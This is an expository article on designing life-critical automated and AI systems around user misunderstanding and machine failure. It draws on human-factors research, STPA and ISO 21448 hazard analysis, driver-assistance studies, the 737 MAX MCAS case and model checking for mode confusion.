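# Designing life-critical AI systems for user confusion and machine failure

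## What designers have to plan for

A life-critical system is one whose failure or misuse can kill or seriously injure someone. In one hypothetical case, a program on a hospital ward reads each patient's pulse, breathing and blood oxygen and sounds an alert when the pattern suggests that a patient is getting worse. Its designers made it stay silent when a sensor sends no usable signal, because an earlier version woke the ward whenever a sensor clip came loose. One night a clip slips off a patient's finger. The nurse, who has eleven other patients and has heard the program alert correctly for months, takes the silence to mean that the patient is stable, as it has on every previous night. The patient stops breathing and dies, even though the software worked as specified.

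People will misjudge what self-steering cars, aircraft autopilots and software that advises doctors or patients can do, and these systems will sometimes fail. Designers have to plan for both. Much of what they know about this comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and a good part of that knowledge is older than the AI systems they now apply it to.

The nurse's inaction was a use error, which is something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result the designer did not intend. The term does not assign blame. Human performance contributes to about 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, according to Woods and Sarter (1998) in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, but they warn against reading the figure as a case for removing the human or for more training. They treat "human error" as a symptom of how organisations design machines,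 train people and run operations. They also reject blaming the designer. In their account, an accident has several contributors, each necessary but sufficient only together.

### Four causes that need different remedies

Change a detail of the ward case and the cause changes with it, and so does the repair.

In this account, the nurse had a wrong mental model, meaning a wrong picture of what the machine was doing, could do and would do next. She thought silence meant "stable", but it could also mean "no data". A common error of this kind is mode confusion, in which the user believes the machine is in one operating state when it is in another. Users can also misunderstand what the machine needs from them, as when people in an Oxford trial of medical chatbots left out important details. Designers can address these errors through what the machine shows, how many states it has, and how users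 are trained.

A nurse may know that a grey icon means a lost signal but stop looking at it after two hundred uneventful nights. Explaining the icon again would not help. This is automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually worked. A related problem, automation bias, is following a machine's output over other available evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Usage varies, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes reduced vigilance in automation bias. Complacency is a persistent concern with partial automation (Level 2), in which the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. Accident investigators have considered it in crashes of Ford cars running the hands-free BlueCruise system. To address complacency, designers have to keep the user attentive or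 remove the need for the user's attention.

A nurse who is tired of false alerts may turn the speaker down to zero although the manual forbids it. This is foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that a designer could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Better information does little to prevent it, because the user already has that information. In 2016, weeks before the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the system. He reported in an email, which Kahn and colleagues quote, that he had driven past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use". Few drivers can have been better informed. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot played an apparent role. A designer can make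 such misuse harder or remove the reason for it. McNeill also wrote that he had become very comfortable with the system, which sounds like complacency. Because real cases often mix causes in this way, it is safer to check a design against every cause than to attribute each accident to only one.

Finally, the clip may be in place, the speaker on and the nurse attentive, while the model classifies a dangerous heart rhythm as normal. The machine has failed, and the nurse has acted correctly on the information she had. Warnings or training for the nurse can't fix this, so the designer needs an independent check on the model's output, a way to detect when the system faces a case it can't handle reliably, and a safe state for it to fall back to.

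### Where these ideas came from

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stayed on for emergencies. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

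People who monitor an automated system are badly placed to take over from it. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the process is behaving oddly by then. The operator may not know the current state of the process well enough either. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this.

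Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and on more information than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which needs intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in training.

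Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues from other people's studies, and its cases come from the plants and flight decks of its time. Designers still disagree about its recommendation that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge objected to graceful degradation because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the trend until it is beyond control. Designers who aim for graceful degradation today want a system to lose function in steps that are safe and visible to the user, instead of all at once. Making the steps visible answers Bainbridge's objection, as long as users see them.

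Ten years later Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, measured how much a trained user could misunderstand the machine. Twenty airline pilots, one at a time, flew a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their conversion training. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing a route or flying a holding pattern.

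Pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described a procedure that left it connected. The other four disconnected it at once, but one of them did not know why it mattered. Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main sign was that some markings vanished from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, and Sarter and Woods concluded that making something disappear may be a poor way to indicate a fault. The ward monitor in the invented case has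 the same flaw.

The takeoff result is based on what pilots said they would do, and two of them maintained that they would have held the levers back by hand. The sample was also small, and all the pilots flew the same aircraft type. But the pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, which matters for any designer who plans to ask users whether they understand a system. One pilot commented after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this," and the problems were more numerous and more severe than earlier pilot surveys had suggested.

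This and related work produced the concept of an automation surprise, in which the automation does, or fails to do, something the crew did not expect. Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the machine is doing and will do next is weak. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. Most such episodes still end harmlessly because skilled crews compensate for awkward machines, so a clean accident record is weak evidence of a good design.

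In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They use "misuse" to mean overreliance, which includes both the nurse who misreads the silence and the nurse who has stopped looking, though in everyday speech the word suggests someone like McNeill, who knew the rules. "Abuse" is what designers and managers do when they automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation, much as Bainbridge had described.

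"Disuse" is the neglect of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Designers often set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one patient-hour in 1,000 contains a real deterioration, and the ward monitor catches 99 per cent of these and alerts wrongly in only 1 per cent of the other hours. In 100,000 patient-hours, the monitor will correctly alert staff to 99 of the 100 deteriorations and give 999 false alerts. Even with this accuracy, about ten alerts in eleven are false, and a nurse who turns the speaker down is reacting to how often the alerts are wrong.

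### What learned models add

People wrote the rules for older automation, so its designers could in principle state what it would do in each mode, though pilots might badly misunderstand it. An engineer could look up the autothrottle's 64-knot threshold, for example. A learned model gets its behaviour from training data. Its designers can still set the conditions in which it is meant to work, which automated-driving engineers call the operational design domain, but they cannot list every case within those conditions in which it will go wrong.

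No existing check closes that gap either. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, reviews the options. Testing and simulation give no formal guarantee. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement, scales poorly and often cannot handle requirements that have no exact formula. Monitoring during operation is less effective because the right answer is not available at the time. According to the report, each new patient in medicine may also fall outside the range of the training data, so whether the model applies is a new question in every case.

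Bainbridge's rule that machines should fail in obvious ways is also harder to meet, because a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph looks just like a right one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures of deployed AI look enough like ordinary operation that users can overlook them. They call the result "calibration debt". Reliance grows with every satisfactory use, faster than the system's record in harder cases warrants, and severe failures are too rare to reduce it. The paper is a perspective piece and its curve is schematic, so it doesn't show how fast the gap widens. The mechanism is familiar from Bainbridge's operators, who stopped monitoring equipment that had worked acceptably for a long time.

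A user's correct mental model can also become outdated when the system changes. Kahn and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes learn of a new function only from the written notes sent with an over-the-air software update, and they do not have to pass an exam on it. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, it added controls and alerts to its Autosteer function through such an update, with a text summary that owners could skip. Updates also make earlier test results less useful. *Science of Safe AI* reports that developers lack statistical tools for rigorously evaluating a medical model after retraining it on new patient data. Some systems change even between updates. An assistant with persistent memory carries material from one session into later ones, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a passing mistake can become a lasting one. A developer can freeze the model and switch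 off its memory, but this leaves known errors in place.

### User-centred and safety-centred design

User-centred design starts from users' needs, habits and preferences, and is judged by how well it serves them. Safety-centred design starts from possible harms and is judged by how well it prevents them, even if that makes the system less convenient. The two approaches agree on many questions, such as the need for a legible display, but they conflicted on the ward. Nurses wanted fewer interruptions, so they were given a monitor that stays silent when a clip comes loose. A designer who had started from the ways a patient can die would have made a lost signal audible and accepted the noise.

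Either approach can fail at its own aim. Bainbridge noted that an interface ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones. Designers can also use customer preference as an excuse. When Woods and Sarter showed designers evidence of confusion, they sometimes replied that they had only provided what the customer asked for. Safety measures that ignore users' habits lead people to mute the speaker, and then the measures protect no one. Woods and Sarter use "human-centred" for a different approach, in which designers study the work, and the sources of error and skill in it, before they build anything. They complained that well-meaning developers usually build the technology first and turn to usability at the end.

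### The order of work

Designers begin by listing the misunderstandings and misuses they expect, assuming that users will make mistakes, game the system and use it in ways nobody intended. Next, they check the machine's operating states for mode confusion, while it is still easy to remove a state, and then work out how to show users what the system can and cannot do. Even users who understand the machine need help staying attentive when they have to supervise it. In a car, that help may include a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is paying attention to the road.

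Some failures will still occur, so the designer must also decide what the system does at its limits. It may degrade gracefully, which means continuing with reduced function, or move to a minimal risk condition, a stable state for a system that cannot continue, such as a vehicle stopped in a safe place. A model that gives advice may abstain, withholding an answer and referring the case to a person or another system. When a person must resume control, the machine issues a takeover request, and the design must give that person enough time and information to act on it. Medical chatbots need separate planning because a patient without medical training decides what information the model receives.

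Users' preferences will conflict with safety requirements at most of these steps, and the designer needs a way to settle those conflicts before testing the whole system. The test results then go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Monitoring continues after release because users' habits keep changing and the model may change too.

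## Listing the misunderstandings and misuses to expect

Suppose that a company is developing an AI adviser for insulin infusions in intensive care. Every hour a nurse measures the glucose in a sample of the patient's blood, and the adviser, a model trained on past patients' records, recommends how fast a pump should deliver insulin. The nurse accepts the rate or enters a different one, and the pump keeps to it until someone changes it. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood glucose far enough to cause brain damage or death, and a sedated patient cannot report the early symptoms.

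The designers begin by describing the users and the settings. "Nurses" is too broad a category, because a specialist with ten years' experience of infusions will make different mistakes from an agency nurse on her first night in the unit. The doctor who sets the target glucose level may never look at the adviser's screen. Some of the work happens at shift handover, or in a lift on the way to a scanner, where the adviser has no network connection. They then break the work into steps, such as confirming that the patient is suitable, drawing the sample, reading the recommendation, accepting or changing it, and pausing the infusion. They should watch real shifts to get this list, because the official procedure leaves out the shortcuts staff take.

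At each step, they ask what a user could wrongly believe. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study of mode confusion in cars, describes three kinds of error to look for. Drivers may misperceive what the system is doing, lack correct knowledge of how it works, or misjudge what its workings mean for safety. Similarly, a nurse who taps "accept" may think the pump has changed its rate when it is still waiting for her to confirm. She may think the adviser accounts for the patient's feeding when it does not. Or she may know that it ignores feeding but assume the hourly sample will reveal any dangerous drop soon enough.

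The designers also list the foreseeable misuse at each step, which EU law will also require for high-risk AI. They then trace the events that would follow from each belief or shortcut until they either find a harm or can show that none would result, and they rank the results. Two established methods make this search more systematic.

### STPA: the user as a controller

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis. It belongs to systems safety, a discipline whose lessons *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. Systems safety attributes accidents to interactions between a system's parts, so an accident can happen even when no part has failed. STPA treats a user as a controller, like a thermostat or an autopilot. A controller gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process it controls.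 For the nurse, this is her mental model, which may be wrong.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. For the adviser, the loss is a patient's death or brain injury. One hazard is that the pump delivers more insulin than the patient needs at that moment.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. The doctor gives the nurse a target, the nurse sets the pump's rate, and the pump acts on the patient. The blood sample gives feedback to the nurse and the adviser, and the adviser sends the nurse a recommendation. This patient gets most of his sugar from liquid feed, which a separate pump pushes through a tube into his stomach. The diagram already shows a gap here, because no arrow runs from the feeding pump to the adviser.

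The analysts ask how each command in the diagram could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a command when the patient needs it, or give it when it causes a hazard. The timing or order might be wrong, or the controller might stop a command too soon or let it run too long. When the analysts ask how "deliver six units an hour" could run too long, they find a dangerous case in which the nurse leaves the insulin running after the feed has stopped.

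The final step is to explain why a competent nurse would do that. Suppose the adviser's screen shows a feeding rate of 60 millilitres an hour, copied from the doctor's order. When the tube blocks, the feeding pump stops but the figure stays on the screen. The nurse takes it as a live reading and concludes that the adviser has allowed for the patient's feeding, so she trusts the rate it recommends. The adviser calculated correctly from its data, both pumps worked as specified, and the nurse followed a recommendation that looked sound. Designers could connect the feeding pump to the adviser, remove the misleading figure, or have the adviser prompt the nurse to check whether the feed is running. The analysts would also look for cases in which the nurse understands the situation correctly but her command doesn't reach the pump.

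STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and a full analysis can produce more scenarios than a team can deal with. It identifies beliefs that would be dangerous, but doesn't show whether any nurse holds them. The results also depend on what the diagram includes. If the analysts leave out the patient's relatives, they are unlikely to consider that a relative might silence an alarm. Kroll and colleagues describe this as a general weakness in how organisations perceive risk, because the real system may be able to behave in ways its designers didn't assume.

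### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. If a car's camera cannot pick out an object in heavy fog, the camera has a "functional insufficiency", and the fog is the "triggering condition" that exposes it.

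The standard accounts for users by analysing reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it divides into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a city, and the car would then not react to pedestrians. Indirect misuse leaves the user less able to prevent harm when the machine behaves dangerously, but does not trigger that behaviour. For example, a driver might have stopped watching the road.

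A team following the standard specifies the function and its operating limits, identifies hazardous behaviour and judges the risk. It then looks for the insufficiencies, triggering conditions and misuse that could cause that behaviour, and changes the design where the risk is too high. Next, it tests the design in known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones. Finally, it judges the remaining risk and plans how to monitor the product in use.

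The standard's questions are easy to apply to medical devices, although it was not written for them. The hazardous behaviour is a recommended rate that is far too high. One insufficiency is that the adviser treats every glucose reading as true. The triggering condition could be a blood sample from a line that has just carried sugar solution, which makes the reading falsely high. A nurse who accepts the new rate without comparing the reading with the last one commits indirect misuse, because she misses the chance to catch the error. Using the adviser on a child would be direct misuse, because its developers trained and tested it only on adults.

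Van der Ploeg and colleagues add a more detailed way to find problems in user interfaces. They diagram every exchange between user and machine and ask whether each message could fail to be sent, noticed or understood. When the adviser displays "Unexpected reading, repeat sample", the screen may have dimmed, the nurse may be facing the patient, or she may think "unexpected" describes the patient's condition and treat him for it. The same questions apply to her messages to the machine.

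The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried this approach on a BMW 740d, first by analysing the owner's manual and then by driving the car near Düsseldorf. After reading the manual carefully, they wrongly assumed that the car would switch itself from hands-on to hands-free assistance when conditions allowed. On the road, the car only displayed that hands-free mode was ready, and switched when the driver let go of the wheel.

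Another problem appeared in the car's traffic-jam mode, which takes over the driving at up to 60 km/h. Seconds after a driver switched it on, the traffic ahead sped up and the car signalled him to take control. He pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the wheel only lightly, and the car did not respond to the pedal. Under the UN regulation for such systems, the accelerator ends automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Other test drivers had responded well to takeover requests when they had no urgent need to speed up. The analysis done on paper had included the possibility that the car would reject a driver's input, but only the test in real traffic revealed a situation in which a sensible driver would give such an input.

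The trial used one car and gives no rates of confusion. The team examined only mode confusion and did not calculate the risk of injury, although the standard requires a judgement of risk. They mapped only changes between modes, so they could have missed false beliefs that form while the car stays in one mode. They assumed that drivers had read the manual and brought no habits from other cars. They did not determine how to find every triggering condition. Engineers can use formal methods to check a state diagram for mode confusion, but those checks can't reveal what habits users have.

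A more serious omission is people who are unfit to use the machine. Van der Ploeg and colleagues use "abuse" to mean driving by someone who could not take over if needed, whereas Parasuraman and Riley use it for bad decisions by designers and managers. Van der Ploeg and colleagues put abuse outside the standard's scope because it is too unpredictable for accurate statistics. Yet designers can predict that some drivers will be drunk or drugged, even if they cannot say how many will use a given function. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated such a case in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In Philadelphia in March 2024, an impaired and speeding driver using Ford's BlueCruise hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. Designers who use the ISO method should add unfit users back to the list.

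### Three finished rows

Both methods add entries to the same list. Three rows for the insulin adviser might look like this, though the designers would have to check the frequencies on real wards.

| Step | False belief or misuse | Path to harm | Rank and reason | Design change and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the current rate | The nurse believes that the adviser receives live data from the feeding pump. It has only the doctor's order. | The tube blocks and the sugar supply stops. Insulin continues, and glucose falls before the next sample. | 1. It can kill, tubes block often, and a sedated patient shows few signs. | Connect the pumps and withdraw the recommendation when feeding stops. Block the feed in a simulated shift and time the nurse's response. |
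| Accepting a new rate | The nurse accepts without comparing the glucose reading with the last one. | Sugar solution contaminates the sample. The adviser recommends far too much insulin, and nobody questions it. | 2. It can kill, but contamination is less common and the jump in the reading is visible. | Require a repeat sample after an implausible jump. Slip a false reading into a busy simulated shift. |
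| Choosing the patient | The nurse believes that the adviser works for anyone on insulin. Its developers tested it only on adults. | The adviser recommends an adult's rate for a child. | 3. It can kill, but children are rare on this ward. | Refuse to run without a confirmed adult age. Ask new staff to set up a child's infusion and see whether they find a way round. |

The table is sorted by severity first. All three rows end in a possible death, so frequency and the chance of noticing decide their order. Many teams score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, which can rank a nuisance above a fatality. A rare overdose that staff would usually catch scores 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, while a confusing label that wastes a minute on every shift may score 1 × 5 × 4 = 20. Sorting by severity first avoids this and limits the damage from optimistic estimates. Kroll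 and colleagues point out that organisations often assume a failure is improbable and then ignore it.

### Finding out what users believe

Designers can list dangerous beliefs on their own, but they need to hear from users to learn which ones are common. Asking nurses whether they understand the adviser is of little use, because they may be unaware of gaps in their knowledge, as the pilots Sarter and Woods studied were. An interviewer learns more by asking nurses to predict, for example, what the adviser will recommend if the feed stops, and to explain why. Nurses can also describe the last time a device surprised them, or say which alarms their colleagues silence. Interviews can begin before designers have anything to show, though people may leave out habits they know break the rules.

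Designers can use an early prototype to see how a user forms a false belief while the design is still easy to change. Paper screens and a dummy pump may be enough. The designers simulate an ordinary hour, block the feed, then stop the exercise and ask the nurse what she thinks is happening. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe how the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV used this technique, called a freeze probe, in a virtual-reality driving simulator.

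Ford found several false beliefs through test drives while it was developing BlueCruise. *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, describes internal documents about the tests that Ford gave to NHTSA. In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise, a rival hands-free system, on a highway in Michigan. If Super Cruise lets the car drift out of its lane, the driver has to steer it back, but one in four participants believed the system would do so. Eighty per cent missed the first signal to take back control, a flashing green light, although they noticed later warnings. Participants also worried that they and other drivers would become complacent.

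In 2019 Ford tested its own unfinished system on Highway 101 in California. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct cruise-control button, and 60 per cent believed that the car would steer itself back into its lane. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10 per cent did not respond to the first warnings. Ford therefore knew of the dangerous false belief about steering two years before it launched the full hands-free product in 2021. The figures can't show whether Ford's design was more confusing than its rival's, because the Michigan sample was small (one in four means about ten people) and the two studies used different systems on different roads.

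Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it had refined the dashboard graphics and alert messages before the launch. It said that novices improved quickly and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after one drive. Ford also said that it had found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research since the launch, and that the system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. General Motors replied that the 2018 study does not reflect its current system or its customers' familiarity with hands-free driving.

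If Ford's account of the later tests is right, the company corrected much of the initial misunderstanding. But a test after one drive can't detect complacency, which the 2018 participants had already worried about. NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either fatal BlueCruise crash it investigated, and it warns that familiarity may lead drivers to disengage.

Designers therefore need to go back to people who have used a system for a while. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of 604 regular users of partial automation, conducted by phone and online between January and November 2021 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. The researchers asked whether respondents had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without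 their supervision, which none of the systems could safely do. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they had, compared with 42 per cent of users of Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. NTSB, citing the survey in 2026, gives the range as 12 to 52 per cent.

Reported behaviour followed a similar pattern. Among Super Cruise users, 54 per cent said they at least sometimes looked away from the road for more than a few seconds with the system on, compared with 12 per cent with it off. The figures were 44 and 19 per cent for Autopilot, and 22 and 10 per cent for ProPILOT Assist.

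Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Autopilot users were more than three times as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to feel comfortable leaving the car unsupervised. The hands-free driving that Super Cruise allowed in some conditions may therefore not be the only cause of the false comfort. Autopilot users were also younger, with a quarter of them under 35, compared with 4 per cent of Super Cruise users. The researchers reached most Super Cruise users by phone and most Autopilot users online, which may have affected the answers. Mueller and colleagues think system design contributes to these attitudes, but they warn that findings from one group of owners may not apply to another.

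The survey question also measured comfort, which is not quite the same as belief. A driver may feel comfortable because she thinks the car is self-driving or because she has become complacent. Mueller and colleagues excluded 256 people who never or almost never used their car's system, so the survey cannot explain disuse. A hospital surveying nurses about the insulin adviser should include those who have stopped using it.

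The answers date from 2021, and carmakers have changed these systems since. More recent evidence comes from recording what drivers do. The NTSB cites a 2025 study of everyday driving in which drivers using a hands-on system received a first warning for taking their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Recordings don't depend on drivers' memory or willingness to admit misuse, but they can't show what a driver believed, so designers need interviews as well.

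### An untested assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

Analysts rank a hazard lower if they expect the user to notice and correct it. This assumption about people needs testing as much as any claim about the machine. Boeing made such an assumption about how pilots would respond to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the 737 MAX. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the assumption entered the aircraft's safety assessment.

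The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this during manual flight by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two angle sensors could activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

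Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. That procedure ends with the pilots using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor and then adjusting the stabiliser by hand. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Based on them, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and covers effects such as reduced control or a heavier crew workload. The classification sets the requirements for equipment, procedures and training.

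Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier control forces and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty angle sensor as the cause of the movement. That fault would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore measured how pilots respond to the stabiliser movement without these other warnings.

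Three crews later met the whole combination. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the stick shaker ran throughout. The crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. On the aircraft's next flight, with another crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

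The FAA then issued an emergency directive requiring pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew appears to have used the switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest the switches were no longer in cutout shortly before the crash. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

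The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the board had not analysed the pilots' actions. Its findings therefore support criticism of Boeing's assessment, but not a judgement of the crews. Kroll and colleagues add that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the new function. Boeing argued to regulators that the function's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

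The weakness predated the 737 MAX. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop ways to validate assumptions about pilots' responses and require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure. The recommendations covered other airliners as well as the 737 MAX, because manufacturers may have relied on similar assumptions when designing them.

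The top row of the insulin analysis could go wrong in the same way. If the designers test only whether a nurse stops the insulin when the adviser withdraws its recommendation, most nurses may pass. On a real ward, the blocked tube also sets off the feeding pump's alarm, and a nurse may deal with the tube first while the insulin keeps running, so the simulated shift has to include that alarm.

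## Checking for mode confusion

Simulated shifts and test drives cover only the sequences of events that someone thought to try. Mode confusion often depends on an unusual sequence, such as a button press just after the machine changes state. Most machines have few operating states, so a designer can search for these sequences systematically, by hand or with software.

### How users lose track of the state

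A control may do different things in different states. In the BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested, the accelerator overrides the system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In the traffic-jam mode, which BMW calls Personal Pilot, the pedal does nothing unless the driver is also holding the wheel.

The machine may also change state by itself. Personal Pilot runs only while more than 30 conditions hold, including a dry road, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves. Drivers can't keep track of all of these, so they can't reliably predict when the mode will end. The manual also left it unclear which mode would follow. In one test, the driver had been using steering assistance before Personal Pilot took over. When Personal Pilot ended, the car returned to fully manual driving. A driver who expected steering assistance to resume would wrongly rely on the car to steer.

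Finally, two states may look or feel alike. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a 2020 on-road study by Wilson and colleagues in which people driving a Tesla Model S thought the car was steering when it was only controlling speed, or doing neither. Drivers often learned of the mistake from the researchers or the car's behaviour rather than the display. One man noticed that a large blue icon was missing from the dashboard only after realising he was having to steer.

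Paying attention does not prevent mode confusion. In a 2018 study by Banks and colleagues, drivers often confused modes even though they were alert and motivated to stay in control. Mica Endsley recorded six months of her own driving in a Model S for a 2017 study, and mode confusion was the most common problem she had with the car. None of the confusions in these studies led to a hazardous situation. The 2025 BMW tests found the same kind of problem in a newer design.

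### Comparing the machine with the user's model

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how software can search for these mismatches. Rushby represents the machine as a finite-state machine, a limited list of states with rules for how each event changes the state. He represents the user's mental model as a second, usually simpler, finite-state machine and runs both on the same events.

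The designer then states an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state the pair can reach. Here, it is that the user's expectation matches what the machine will do. A model checker is a program that begins at the starting state, tries every event in every state it reaches, and checks the invariant each time. If the invariant fails, the program prints an error trace, a list of the events that led to the mismatch. Otherwise it continues until there are no new states to explore.

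The search can be complete because the designer leaves out most of the detail. To study how an autopilot levels off, Rushby needed to know only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude or had reached it. A test pilot in a simulator represents a real pilot better than any such model does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby recommends using both methods.

### An aircraft that did not stop climbing

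Rushby's example comes from Palmer's 1995 report on a NASA study of 22 airline crews in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed "altitude capture", the setting that makes the aircraft stop climbing at the chosen altitude.

Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode that would bring it smoothly to 5,000. It also disarmed altitude capture, because the levelling-off mode now did the same job. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. This cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed its target. In fact, capture had armed, and the autopilot had then disarmed it.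 The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby gave his imagined pilot a simple mental model in which one setting controls how the aircraft climbs and another controls whether it stops climbing at the target altitude. The pilot expects capture, once armed, to stay armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot disarms it. The table shows how the autopilot and this mental model respond to the same events.

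| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot expect it to stop? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | Vertical speed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a new climb rate | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes | No |

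The invariant is:

*pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed OR the autopilot is levelling off)*

When the aircraft nears 5,000 feet, the right-hand side is still true because the autopilot is levelling off. The pilot's model leaves out that mode, but this does no harm yet. After the pilot selects a new climb rate, both conditions on the right are false, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to stop climbing. The model checker found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer.

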